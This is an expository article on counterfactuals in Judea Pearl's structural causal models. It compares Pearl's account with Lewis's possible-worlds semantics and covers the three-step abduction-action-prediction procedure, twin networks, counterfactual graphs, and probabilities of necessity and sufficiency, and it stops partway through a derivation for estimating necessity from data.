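# Counterfactuals, twin networks and probabilities of causation in Judea Pearl's Causality

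## What a counterfactual means in a structural model, and how Lewis's account differs

A counterfactual is a conditional sentence about what would have happened had something been otherwise, such as "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." Philosophers use counterfactuals to analyse causation, and courts use them to decide liability. A plaintiff who blames a defendant for an injury must usually prove that the injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's act. It is hard to state when a counterfactual is true. A struck match lights only if it is dry and has oxygen around it, and the sentence mentions neither condition. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the problem in 1947, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) recounts. Some actual facts, such as the oxygen, have to carry over into the imagined situation, but others, such as the match's staying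 unlit, must not. Goodman found no way to sort them without appealing to counterfactuals.

In his book *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009), the computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a situation by a set of equations, one for each mechanism at work in it. To evaluate a counterfactual, he changes the equation that the "if" part concerns and leaves the others alone. In the seventh chapter, *The Logic of Structure-Based Counterfactuals* (Pearl 2009), he develops this definition and compares it with the older account of the philosopher David Lewis, who explained counterfactuals through possible worlds. In the ninth chapter, Pearl uses the definition to ask how probable it is that one event caused another.

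### Equations, interventions and potential responses

Factors outside a structural causal model determine its background variables, written U. Every other variable has an equation, v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i), where pa_i are its "parents" (the modelled variables that influence it directly) and u_i are some of the background variables. The last component of the model is a probability distribution P(u) over the background variables. A full assignment u describes one individual case, such as a particular patient, and determines the values of all the other variables through the equations. All the uncertainty in the model is therefore uncertainty about u.

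Each model has a graph, with an arrow from every parent to the variable it influences. In Pearl's garden example in *Probabilities of causation*, the season influences both rain and the sprinkler, these influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, which makes the model "recursive", or free of feedback. Such a model always has exactly one solution, which one can find by working down the arrows.

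An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The result is a submodel, M_x. Someone who finds the sprinkler on may infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. Turning the sprinkler on is an intervention, so it gives no information about the season, because it removes the equation through which the season affects the sprinkler.

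The potential response Y_x(u) is the value that Y takes in case u when one solves the submodel M_x. Pearl defines the counterfactual "Y would have been y, had X been x" as true in case u exactly when Y_x(u) = y. Deleting the old equation for X is essential to this definition. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, notes that Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher came close to the same definition in 1966. They did not delete the equation, and so could not reconcile the supposition that X is x with the observation that X is something else.

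Pearl's firing squad shows the definition at work. A court may order an execution (U = 1). The captain signals if the court orders it, two riflemen A and B fire if the captain signals, and the prisoner dies if either of them fires:

- C = U
- A = C
- B = C
- D = A or B

Suppose the court gave the order (U = 1). Then the captain signalled, both riflemen fired and the prisoner died. To find out whether the prisoner would have died had A not fired, we replace A = C with A = 0 and solve again with U = 1. The captain still signals, B still fires and the prisoner still dies, so D_{A=0}(1) = 1. Had the captain not signalled, neither rifleman would have fired and the prisoner would have lived, so D_{C=0}(1) = 0. In this example the case u is known. When only some evidence about u is available, a three-step procedure first uses it to update the probabilities of the background variables.

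Pearl's analysis also distinguishes two sentences that philosophers have long compared. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." Pearl treats "didn't" as evidence added to an unchanged model in which Kennedy's death remains a known fact, so someone else must have killed him. "Hadn't" changes the model itself, and Kennedy's death can no longer be taken as given.

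### Composition, effectiveness, reversibility and consistency

David Galles and Pearl, in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998), singled out three rules that potential responses obey. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern restated them, with one correction, in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011). They hold for every case u:

- Composition: if W_x(u) = w, then Y_{xw}(u) = Y_x(u). If W would equal w anyway once X is x, then forcing W to be w as well makes no difference to Y.
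- Effectiveness: X_{xw}(u) = x. A variable that one sets to x has the value x, whatever else one sets.
- Reversibility: if Y_{xw}(u) = y and W_{xy}(u) = w, for distinct variables Y and W, then Y_x(u) = y. Suppose that, with X at x, forcing W to w yields Y = y, and forcing Y to y yields W = w. Then Y equals y even when one forces neither.

Halpern added the word "distinct" as a correction. If Y and W were the same variable, effectiveness would always make both premises true, and the rule would imply that every variable already has whatever value an intervention could set it to.

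Composition holds because the solution of M_x contains W = w. Replacing W's equation with the constant w leaves that solution in place, and the modified model has no other solution. In a model without feedback, reversibility follows from composition because at least one of W and Y has no influence on the other. If W has no influence on Y, then Y_x(u) = Y_{xw}(u) = y. If Y has no influence on W, then W_x(u) = W_{xy}(u) = w, and composition gives Y_x(u) = Y_{xw}(u) = y.

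Composition also yields the rule of consistency, on which later derivations depend. Take the case where there is no prior intervention, so that the subscript x disappears. Composition now reads: if W(u) = w, then Y_w(u) = Y(u). Writing X for W gives

if X(u) = x, then Y_x(u) = Y(u).

If a patient took a drug, the outcome she would have had under the drug is the outcome she had. Without this rule, observed data would give no information about potential responses.

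### Lewis's closest worlds

Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) ranks possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been, by how close each is to the actual world. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. If there is no closest world with A because there is always a closer one, Lewis instead requires that some world with both A and C be closer than any world with A and without C. If no world with A is available, he counts the sentence as true. The account explains why adding to an antecedent can change whether a counterfactual is true. In the closest worlds where I strike the match, there is oxygen and the match lights. Worlds where I strike it in a room without oxygen are farther away, and there it does not light.

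Lewis at first took closeness to be overall similarity in the ordinary sense. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that this makes "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" false, though it seems true. A world in which Nixon presses the button and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more similar to the actual world than one in which the war happens.

Lewis replied in 1979 with a ranking of what counts towards similarity, in decreasing order of importance:

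1. Avoid big, widespread violations of the laws of nature ("big miracles").
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match perfectly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations ("little miracles").
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity of particular facts.

A small miracle in Nixon's brain is enough to make him press the button, and war then follows by law. The world where a short circuit prevents the war needs a further miracle. That miracle makes it only approximately similar to the actual world, since pressing the button still leaves traces, and Lewis gives approximate similarity almost no weight. The war world is therefore closer to the actual one.

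An example from Sidney Morgenbesser is a problem for Lewis's ranking. You decline to bet on a coin toss, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" seems plainly true, though it holds fixed a particular fact from after the imagined bet, that the coin landed heads. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. A structural model handles this one easily. If betting has no arrow into the coin, intervening on the bet leaves the coin's equation and its background variable unchanged, so the coin still lands heads.

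In Pearl's own treatment of the Nixon example, only the equation for the button changes. Disconnecting the wire would be an additional change that the antecedent does not require, so the missiles fly. In *Causality* he says that "principled mini-surgeries" take the place of Lewis's "elusive" miracles. Similarity between worlds can be derived from the surgery afterwards, if needed. Pearl adds that the probabilistic version of his procedure amounts to what Lewis called imaging, which moves each world's probability to the closest worlds where the antecedent holds. This equivalence requires that worlds with equal histories count as equally similar and receive probability in proportion to their prior probabilities.

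Lewis wanted to say what makes counterfactuals true without presupposing any, whereas Pearl takes the structural equations as given. Philosophers still dispute whether one can explain what a structural equation means without saying how one variable would respond if others were changed. If not, the equations already presuppose counterfactuals, and Pearl's account is circular in the way Goodman feared. That would matter a good deal for a philosophical analysis of counterfactuals, but much less to an epidemiologist or a court, who can argue over a stated equation more readily than over the closeness of possible worlds.

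### How far the two logics agree

The structural account and Lewis's differ in what makes a counterfactual true, but they may still allow the same inferences. Galles and Pearl claimed in 1998 that, for models without feedback, the structural account places no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's. Halpern found that the claim is correct on one reading, but that their argument for it is faulty.

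Composition and effectiveness hold in Lewis's framework once each world assigns every variable exactly one value, but reversibility can fail. Halpern's counterexample has three variables, X1, X2 and X3, each 0 or 1. The actual world is (0, 0, 0), the next closest is (1, 0, 0), the one after that is (1, 1, 1), and the rest are further away. The closest world where X1 and X2 are both 1 is (1, 1, 1), where X3 is also 1. The same world is the closest one where X1 and X3 are both 1, and X2 is 1 there. Reversibility would therefore require X2 to be 1 in the closest world where X1 is 1, but that world is (1, 0, 0), where X2 is 0.

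The two accounts agree again if Lewis's framework is also restricted. A ranking of worlds is recursive if the variables can be ordered so that supposing a change in a later variable never alters an earlier one. Pearl told Halpern in 2010 that he had meant "recursive" to apply to both structural models and rankings of worlds. Halpern proved that exactly the same sentences are valid in the recursive versions of both, provided that antecedents only assign values to variables ("X = x and Z = z") and contain no "or".

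Things come apart in models with feedback, even when every submodel has exactly one solution. Halpern built one from three variables arranged in a ring, where each is 1 exactly when the variable before it is 1 and the variable after it is 0. Left alone, all three are 0. The interventions give:

- X1 = 1 makes X2 = 1 and X3 = 0.
- X2 = 1 makes X3 = 1 and X1 = 0.
- X3 = 1 makes X1 = 1 and X2 = 0.

No ranking of worlds can reproduce this pattern. Consider a closest world in which at least one of the three variables is 1, and suppose X1 is 1 there. This world is then also one of the closest with X1 = 1, so X2 is 1 and X3 is 0. But since X2 is 1, it is also one of the closest worlds with X2 = 1, so X3 is 1, which is a contradiction. Starting from X2 or X3 leads to a similar contradiction.

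| Rule | Structural models without feedback | Structural models with feedback and unique solutions | Rankings of worlds in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | holds | holds | holds |
| Effectiveness | holds | holds | holds |
| Reversibility | holds | holds | can fail |
| No three-way ring | holds | can fail | holds |

The proof also shows that Galles and Pearl were wrong to dismiss Lewis's axiom about antecedents with "or". They thought it irrelevant because their own language contained no such antecedents. The three sentences about the ring contain no "or" either, but the argument against them uses "X1 = 1 or X2 = 1 or X3 = 1", and Halpern showed that one cannot derive the conclusion without an axiom for "or". The axiom can therefore restrict what holds in their language even though the language cannot express it. The mistake matters little in practice, since Halpern knew of no interesting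 real situation captured by a model with both feedback and unique solutions, and he doubted that such models represent causation well.

### Reasoning from effects back to causes

A witness to the execution might say: "Had A not fired, the captain would not have signalled, and the prisoner would be alive." This is a backtracking counterfactual, which reasons from an effect to its cause. On Pearl's definition it is false, because setting A = 0 removes the equation that makes A depend on the captain's signal, so the captain still signals (C_{A=0}(1) = 1).

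People do sometimes accept backtracking counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Frank Jackson's example of a thrill-seeking but not suicidal friend on the edge of a roof. It sounds right to say that if your friend were to jump, they would fall to their death, but also that, had they jumped, there would have been a net in place. Surgery on the jump makes only the first claim true. Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, reports that backtracking counterfactuals usually come out false on Lewis's 1979 analysis too. For Lewis this depends on contingent facts about the world and its laws, whereas in a structural model without feedback it follows from the definition.

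English grammar also doesn't reliably mark which operation a speaker has in mind. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington observed in 2008 that a "would have" sentence can also express what the evidence supported. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration of her point, the FBI has narrowed Kennedy's possible assassins to Oswald and someone named Jones. Asked why she had brought Jones in, the director could truly answer that if it hadn't been Oswald, it would have been Jones. Her wording is counterfactual, but her reasoning is the kind that Pearl assigns to "didn't". His definition therefore covers the use of "would have" that matters for the effects of actions, but not the evidential use.

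### Antecedents with "or"

Pearl also restricts the antecedents of counterfactuals. An antecedent may set several variables at once, but Pearl sets aside actions of the form do(X = x or X = x') because they complicate the probabilities. It is also unclear how such an action would change the model, since it does not specify which constant should replace the equation for X. This does not affect the probabilities of causation, whose antecedents each set one variable to one value, but it leaves the definition incomplete as a general account of counterfactuals.

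Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, filled the gap by considering every intervention that would make the antecedent true. "If A or B, then C" is true when C results from bringing about A, from bringing about B, and from bringing about both. One logical drawback is that replacing an antecedent with a logically equivalent one can change whether the counterfactual is true. For example, "I strike the match" is equivalent to "I strike it with oxygen present or I strike it without oxygen". If the second could replace the first, Briggs's rule for "or" would let us infer from "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" that the match would have lit without oxygen, which is false.

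Modus ponens, the inference from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", also fails, though only when Q is itself a conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* presents Briggs's counterexample, about a captain and a soldier, which carries over to the firing squad. Take the sentence "If A had fired, then even if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died." It is true, because if we set A = 1 and then C = 0, A's shot still kills the prisoner. A did fire, yet it is false that if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died. Setting A to the value it already has changes no fact in the case, but it cuts the link from captain to rifleman, and the inner conditional depends on that link. Fisher (2017) replies to the counterexample in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*. Some sacrifice may be unavoidable,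 because Allan Gibbard proved in 1981 that, given modest further assumptions, a conditional cannot keep modus ponens and also treat "if P, then if Q, R" as "if P and Q, R", unless "if P, then Q" means no more than "not P, or Q".

An experiment shows that complex antecedents are also a problem for Lewis's account. In *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018) described a light controlled by a switch at each end of a hallway. The light is on when both switches are in the same position and off otherwise. Both switches are currently up, so the light is on. The researchers recruited people in the United States through an online labour market and asked each to judge one target sentence as true, false or indeterminate, along with a control sentence. After they removed people who failed the control or were not native speakers of American English, 1,425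 responses remained.

| If ... | the light would be ... | Responses | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| switch A was down | off | 256 | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| switch B was down | off | 235 | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| A or B was down | off | 362 | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| A and B were not both up | off | 372 | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| A and B were not both up | on | 200 | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

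"A or B is down" and "A and B are not both up" are true in the same situations, and a pretest confirmed that people treat them that way. With both switches down, 81% judged the "or" sentence true and 91% the "not both" sentence. People could also process "not both" inside a conditional. When the researchers changed the wiring so that the light was on only when both switches were up, 85% accepted that it would be off if the switches were not both up.

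The result conflicts with Lewis's account however one measures closeness. In any closest world where the switches are not both up, A is down or B is down. If A is down, that world is also one of the closest worlds where A is down, and the light is off in all of those if the sentence about A is true. The same holds for B. So anyone who accepts the two single-switch sentences should also accept the "not both" sentence, but few people accepted it. Each participant judged only one of these sentences, so the experiment did not show any individual accepting the first two and rejecting the third. But if about 66% and 65% accept the single-switch sentences, at least 31% must accept both, which is more than the 22% who accepted the "not both" sentence.

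Pearl's definition matches the majority judgment on the single-switch sentences, because intervening on A leaves B up and the light goes off. It doesn't cover the other three sentences. Briggs's rule, which extends the definition, makes the "or" sentence false because the light is on when both switches are down, but 69% of people judged it true. The rule also treats "not both up" as equivalent to "A not up or B not up", so it can't explain why people judged the two sentences differently. Extending a structural model with a ranking of worlds also fails, because every such ranking validates the inference that people rejected.

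Ciardelli and colleagues propose instead that "or" introduces two separate suppositions, each evaluated with the other switch left where it is. "Not both up" is a single supposition about both switches, so neither position is held fixed and the state of the light is left open. Their proposal draws on Pearl's causal models and gives up minimal change. Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, describes several wrong predictions of the proposal and traces them to the general difficulty that an antecedent often does not specify which intervention to perform. The effect may also depend on exact phrasing, a question that Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg pursued in a follow-up study, *Alternatives in counterfactuals*. Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with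 a probability, a weighted average over the submodels that make the antecedent true. In the hallway example, the probability that the light would be off then depends on the weight given to the submodel with both switches down.

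## Computing a counterfactual: three steps and the twin network

Often we have only partial evidence about a case, such as that a prisoner is dead. If several cases u fit that evidence, the counterfactual has a probability instead of a truth value. *Reasoning with Cause and Effect* (Pearl, 1999) gives a theorem for computing that probability in three steps.

### Abduction, action and prediction

Given evidence e, the probability that Y would have been y, had X been x, is

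P(Y_x = y | e) = Σ P(u | e), summed over the cases u in which Y_x(u) = y.

The formula follows from the definitions. In each case u, the equations settle whether the evidence holds and also what Y would have been under X = x. The probability that e holds and Y_x = y is therefore the total P(u) of the cases where both are true, and dividing by P(e) gives the formula. The three steps are:

1. Abduction (reasoning from evidence to its explanation) takes the distribution P(u) and the evidence e, and gives the updated distribution P(u | e).
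2. Action takes the original equations and the antecedent X = x, and gives the submodel M_x.
3. Prediction takes M_x and P(u | e), solves for Y in each case, and adds up the probabilities of the cases where Y = y.

If there is no evidence, abduction changes nothing and the procedure predicts the effect of an intervention. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that without an antecedent, the action step does nothing and the result is an ordinary conditional probability.

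Abduction has to come before action because the antecedent may change the facts we have observed. If we first stopped rifleman A from firing and then conditioned on the prisoner's death, we would be assuming that the prisoner dies in the submodel where we want to find out whether he dies. We can add facts directly to the submodel if the antecedent cannot affect them. For example, if the captain gave no signal and we ask what would happen if A fired, we can add the fact that there was no signal.

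### The nervous rifleman

In the previous section's firing squad example, A fired only on the captain's signal. In Pearl's probabilistic version, A also fires when nervous (W = 1), so the equation for A becomes A = C or W. The other equations stay the same. The court orders the execution with probability 0.5, and A is nervous with probability 0.1, independently of the order. Given that the prisoner died, we want the probability that he would have lived had A not fired.

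| Court order (U) | A nervous (W) | Prior probability | Prisoner | Probability given his death | Had A not fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.05 | dies | 0.05/0.55 ≈ 0.09 | dies |
| yes | no | 0.45 | dies | 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82 | dies |
| no | yes | 0.05 | dies | 0.05/0.55 ≈ 0.09 | lives |
| no | no | 0.45 | lives | 0 | lives |

In the abduction step, we rule out the last row and divide the probabilities of the other three by their total, 0.55. In the action step, we replace A's equation with A = 0. In the resulting submodel, the prisoner dies exactly when B fires, which happens exactly when the court gives the order. Only the third of the remaining rows has no order, so the probability that the prisoner would have survived is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. A fires in all three rows, so learning that A fired would not change the answer.

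If someone forbids A to fire before anything has happened, the prisoner lives with probability 0.5, the chance that the court gives no order. That figure includes the last row (prior probability 0.45), where nobody would have fired anyway. The prisoner's death rules out this row and raises the probability of an order from 0.5 to 0.91. After an order, B would have killed the prisoner even if A had not fired.

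Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat an example in which the two questions have different answers. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin toss, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing heads instead of tails has an interventional effect of zero, since both guesses are equally likely to win. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have earned you $10,000.

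### Why conditional probabilities are not enough

A Bayesian network consists of a graph and, for each variable, a table of its probabilities given its parents. In a causal Bayesian network the arrows also represent causal influence, so we can predict the effect of an intervention by replacing the table of the variable being set. The tables specify how often each outcome occurs under each setting of the parents, but not whether the same individuals would have that outcome under different settings.

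A rifleman who fires half the time, whether or not the captain signals, could be following either of two mechanisms. He might ignore the captain and toss a coin to decide whether to fire, or he might toss a coin to decide whether to obey the captain or do the opposite. Both mechanisms give the same table of conditional probabilities, with 1/2 in every entry. If the captain signalled and the rifleman fired, then without the signal the first rifleman would certainly still have fired, and the second certainly would not have. Only the equations distinguish the two mechanisms. In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, Balke and Pearl (1994) found that a probability distribution over the mechanisms gives exact answers, whereas conditional probabilities on the observed variables give only bounds.

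In *Causality*, Pearl remarked that the three steps also work in a causal Bayesian network, with abduction updating the root variables (those without parents). Sander Beckers showed in 2023 that this is wrong. Galhotra and Halpern (2024) give a simple counterexample in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, using the graph U → Y → X. U is always 1, Y equals U, and when Y is 1, X is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Suppose we observe X = 1, make no intervention, and ask for the probability that X = 1. The answer must be 1, but the three steps give 1/2, because the only root, U, was already certain and so abduction changes nothing.

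The procedure fails because the chance element that decides X is in X's table, which abduction does not update. A structural model puts that element in a background variable, so the evidence updates it. Beckers also gave a more general counterexample, and there is no obvious way to repair the procedure.

A causal Bayesian network can still give a single answer if we assume, as Galhotra and Halpern do, that the outcomes a variable would have under different settings of its parents are independent of each other. For the rifleman above, firing on the signal would then be no evidence of what he would have done without it, so the answer is 1/2. The assumption is reasonable if the model includes everything that influences him, but not if some hidden trait, such as nervousness, affects what he does both with and without a signal.

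In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) starts from a dispute between Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid and arrives at an equivalent account. Pearl assumes that one can always make a probabilistic model deterministic by adding background variables. Dawid objects that these variables often correspond to nothing real, and concludes that counterfactuals are meaningless in such cases. Beckers accepts the objection but argues that counterfactuals can still be meaningful there. His account requires the model to include every cause of its variables, which is hard to establish except for systems that people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

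### Building the twin network

The three steps give the right answer in a structural model, but abduction can require a lot of memory. In the example, the court's order (U) and A's nervousness (W) are independent at first but become dependent once we know that the prisoner died. If there was no order, A must have been nervous, but if there was an order, the probability that A was nervous is still 0.1. We therefore have to store the joint distribution of U and W. For 30 independent yes-or-no background variables, 30 probabilities are enough. If evidence makes them all dependent, the joint distribution can require more than a billion.

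Balke and Pearl's twin network, introduced in 1994, avoids this by putting the actual and hypothetical worlds in a single model. In the nervous rifleman example, we copy the four modelled variables and mark the copies with a star. The two worlds share the background variables U and W, because the antecedent does not change them. We then cut the arrows into A* and set A* to 0.

| Actual world | Hypothetical world |
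|---|---|
| C = U | C* = U |
| A = C or W | A* = 0 |
| B = C | B* = C* |
| D = A or B | D* = A* or B* |

The counterfactual probability is now the ordinary conditional probability P(D* = 0 | D = 1). Observing the prisoner's death raises the probability of an order, which changes the probabilities of C*, B* and D* through U. D* is 0 exactly when U is 0, so the result is again 0.05/0.55. Standard algorithms for Bayesian networks can do the whole calculation, so the user never has to write down P(u | e). Balke and Pearl (1997), in *Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, describe the calculation as passing evidence through "two loosely coupled Bayesian networks".

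The twin network is almost twice the size of the original, which could make the calculation much slower. Han, Chen and Darwiche (2023), in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, proved a limit on the slowdown. The standard algorithms eliminate variables one at a time, each time using a table over the variable and its current neighbours. If the largest table contains w + 1 variables under the best order of elimination, the graph has treewidth w, and the running time is at most proportional to the number of variables times exp(w). In the twin network, one can follow the same order and eliminate each copy straight after its original. Each table then contains at most the old table's variables and their copies, so the treewidth is at most 2w + 1.

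Computing a counterfactual therefore takes at most roughly the square of the time needed for an ordinary or interventional query. In tests on random models, the difference in time was on average smaller than in this worst case. The result applies to fully specified models, for which we know all the equations and P(u).

### Testing independence across worlds

The twin network is also useful when we know only the graph, because it can show that a counterfactual variable is independent of an observed one. The test is d-separation, which checks every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path is blocked if any variable between its ends blocks it. A variable where two arrows meet head to head (→ Z ←) blocks the path unless we observe Z or something that Z influences. Any other variable blocks the path only if we observe it. If every path is blocked, the two variables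 are independent given what we have observed.

Take the chain X → Z → Y, where each variable has its own independent background variable. The twin network adds Z* and Y*, the values that Z and Y would have if X were set to x, so Y* is Y_x. Two paths connect X to Y*:

- X → Z ← U_Z → Z* → Y*
- X → Z → Y ← U_Y → Y*

With nothing observed, the head-to-head arrows at Z close the first path and those at Y close the second. Y_x is therefore independent of X. Observing Z opens the first path, so Y_x and X can become dependent. (The second path stays closed.)

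A lone nervous rifleman shows why. Let X be the captain's signal, Z the rifleman's shot and Y the prisoner's death. We learn nothing from the signal alone about whether the prisoner would have died without one. Now suppose we also know that the rifleman fired. If there was no signal, he must have been nervous, so the prisoner would certainly have died without one. If there was a signal, he may have been calm, and the prisoner would probably have lived without it.

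A similar argument explains when researchers can estimate counterfactuals by adjusting for other variables. A set of variables Z meets the "back-door criterion" if X influences none of them and they block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. In *Causal Inference with Graphical Models*, Peña uses the twin network to prove that Y_x is then independent of X given Z. An open path from X to Y_x cannot start with an arrow out of X, because it would have to pass through head-to-head arrows at a variable X influences to reach the other world. Z contains no variables that X influences, so the path would be blocked there. An open path must therefore start with an arrow into X, but then the original graph would contain an open path that the criterion rules out.

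Peña applies this to a job-training programme whose critics say that the people who enrol are more resourceful and would have found work anyway. To answer them, we need to know how many participants would have been hired had they not enrolled. If background characteristics Z such as age and education meet the criterion, the probability is

P(Y_{X=0} = 1 | X = 1) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = 0, Z = z) P(Z = z | X = 1).

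We take the hiring rate of non-participants with each set of characteristics and weight it by how common those characteristics are among participants.

### When two copies are the same variable

If the twin network separates two variables, they are independent. The converse can fail, as Ilya Shpitser and Pearl showed. Suppose drug D affects a symptom Y through an intermediate symptom Z, while drug X affects Y by another route. Changing the dose of X would not change D or Z, so D* = D and Z* = Z. Once we know Z, the dose of D therefore tells us nothing more about Y_x. But the twin network has separate nodes for the copies, and the path

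D ← U_D → D* → Z* → Y*

looks open, because we have observed Z and not Z*. The graph does not show that Z and Z* are equal, so d-separation misses a true independence.

Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, repair the graph by merging such copies. Their algorithm starts at the roots and works down the arrows. It merges two copies if they have the same equation and background variables, and if their corresponding parents are either the same node or have the same value. In the example, D merges with D*, then Z with Z*. The path becomes D → Z → Y*, and observing Z blocks it. The algorithm also handles queries about three or more worlds, and it detects when a query has probability zero because it gives different values to copies that turn out to be equal. Shpitser and Pearl use the resulting "counterfactual graph" to determine which counterfactual probabilities can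 be calculated from experimental data.

Some merges depend on the values that the query mentions, so testing whether two variables are independent whatever their values might require a separate graph for every combination of values. Correa and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models*, avoid this with an "ancestral multi-world network". They first remove from each counterfactual any intervention that cannot affect it, so Z_x in the drug example becomes Z. They then keep only the variables in question and those that influence them in the relevant worlds. Finally, they add a shared background variable wherever a variable still appears in several versions or two variables have a common background cause. In the drug example, no duplicates remain. They proved that d-separation on this network finds every independence that the causal graph implies.

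Thomas Richardson and James Robins proposed a different solution in 2013, the single-world intervention graph. It splits the treatment into two nodes. One is the value that X takes naturally, which keeps the incoming arrows, and the other is the value x that we impose, which keeps the outgoing ones. The chain becomes an isolated X beside x → Z_x → Y_x, so Y_x is clearly independent of X. The graph cannot show what happens once we observe Z, because it contains only Z_x. It also never contains the outcomes under two different treatments, Y_x and Y_x', together. Many researchers regard this as an advantage because, as Wang and colleagues note, even a randomised experiment cannot reveal how those two outcomes depend on each other.

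Correa and Bareinboim compare the methods for a graph with n variables and m arrows, where a query mentions z different interventions and each variable has at most d values:

| Graph | Can test any independence between its worlds | Finds every independence it can test | Time needed grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin network | yes | no | n + m |
| Single-world intervention graph | no | yes | n + m |
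| Shpitser and Pearl's counterfactual graph | yes | conjectured | dⁿ(n + m) |
| Ancestral multi-world network | yes | yes | z(n + m) |

They also give three rules for rewriting counterfactual probabilities:

- Consistency, familiar from the previous section: we may add or remove an intervention that sets X to the value it would have anyway.
- Independence: we may add or remove an observation if the multi-world network separates it from the outcome, given the other observations.
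- Exclusion: we may add or remove an intervention that has no causal path to the outcome.

These rules extend Pearl's earlier do-calculus, which covers only interventions. They are also complete, meaning that if a causal graph and the available observational and experimental data determine a counterfactual probability, it can be derived using these rules and the ordinary laws of probability.

The rules even cover counterfactuals inside other counterfactuals. In one of Correa and Bareinboim's examples, exercise (X) affects heart disease (Y) partly by changing cholesterol (W). To isolate the rest of the effect, they ask how the risk of disease would change if exercise went from x to x' while each person's cholesterol stayed at the level it would have had under x. The rules reduce this to

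Σ_w [P(y | x', w) − P(y | x, w)] P(W_x = w).

Observational data give the two terms in brackets. In this graph, the last factor cannot be estimated from observational data, so it has to come from an experiment that sets people's exercise and measures their cholesterol.

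## Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

To win an injury claim, a plaintiff usually has to show only that it is "more probable than not" that the injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's act. With a full structural model, a court could compute this probability by abduction, action and prediction. In practice, it has only statistics about other people, from experiments or from records of who was exposed and who fell ill. Pearl worked out which assumptions make it possible to compute this probability from such statistics.

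### Three definitions

Let x mean that the possible cause occurred and x' that it did not, and let y and y' mean the same for the effect. Write y_x for "the effect would occur if the cause were present" and y'_{x'} for "the effect would not occur if the cause were absent". Pearl defines three probabilities:

- Probability of necessity: PN = P(y'_{x'} | x, y). Given that cause and effect both occurred, how probable is it that the effect would have been absent without the cause?
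- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(y_x | x', y'). Given that neither occurred, how probable is it that the cause would have produced the effect?
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(y_x, y'_{x'}). How probable is it that the effect would occur with the cause and not without it?

PN is the quantity for a plaintiff who took a drug and fell ill, and PS is the one for a healthy person who is thinking of taking it. The three are connected by

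PNS = P(x, y) PN + P(x', y') PS.

To prove this, we consider the people who would have the effect with the cause but not without it. We split them into two groups according to whether the cause occurred. Those for whom it occurred have the effect, by consistency, so their proportion of the population is P(x, y, y'_{x'}), which equals P(x, y) PN. Those for whom it did not occur lack the effect, so their proportion is P(x', y', y_x), which equals P(x', y') PS.

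### Match and oxygen

A fire breaks out after someone strikes a match. The fire would not have started without the match, nor without oxygen, so each has a PN of 1. Yet people name the match as the cause. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, explains this preference through PS. Suppose that oxygen is present with probability p_o, close to 1, and that someone independently strikes a match with probability p_m, close to 0. When there is no match, striking one would start a fire if oxygen is present, so the match has a PS of p_o. When there is no oxygen, supplying it would start a fire only if someone were striking a match, so oxygen has a PS of p_m.

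PS can differ from the effect of an intervention. If a single fair coin decides whether match and oxygen are both present or both absent, making someone strike a match starts a fire half the time. But wherever nobody has struck a match there is no oxygen, so the PS of the match is 0. (Pearl also considers two independent coins and reports a PS of 1/3. He conditions there only on the absence of fire. Conditioning on the absence of the match as well, as his definition requires, gives 1/2.)

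Sufficiency alone would also give poor explanations. A shot from 1,000 metres rarely hits anyone, so its PS is low, but if it does kill someone, the shooter is plainly responsible. Pearl still thinks courts should consider PS, because it bears on what a defendant could foresee. Someone who lights a match should expect oxygen to be present, but someone who leaves oxygen in a room need not expect a match. He leaves open how much weight the law should give to necessity and to sufficiency.

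### Estimating necessity from data

A randomised trial estimates P(y_x) and P(y_{x'}), the proportions of the whole population that would have the effect if everyone or no one were exposed. Observational data give the proportions in which exposure and effect actually occur together, such as P(x, y). To connect the two, we split P(y) and P(y_{x'}) by actual exposure:

P(y) = P(x, y) + P(x', y)

P(y_{x'}) = P(x, y_{x'}) + P(x', y)

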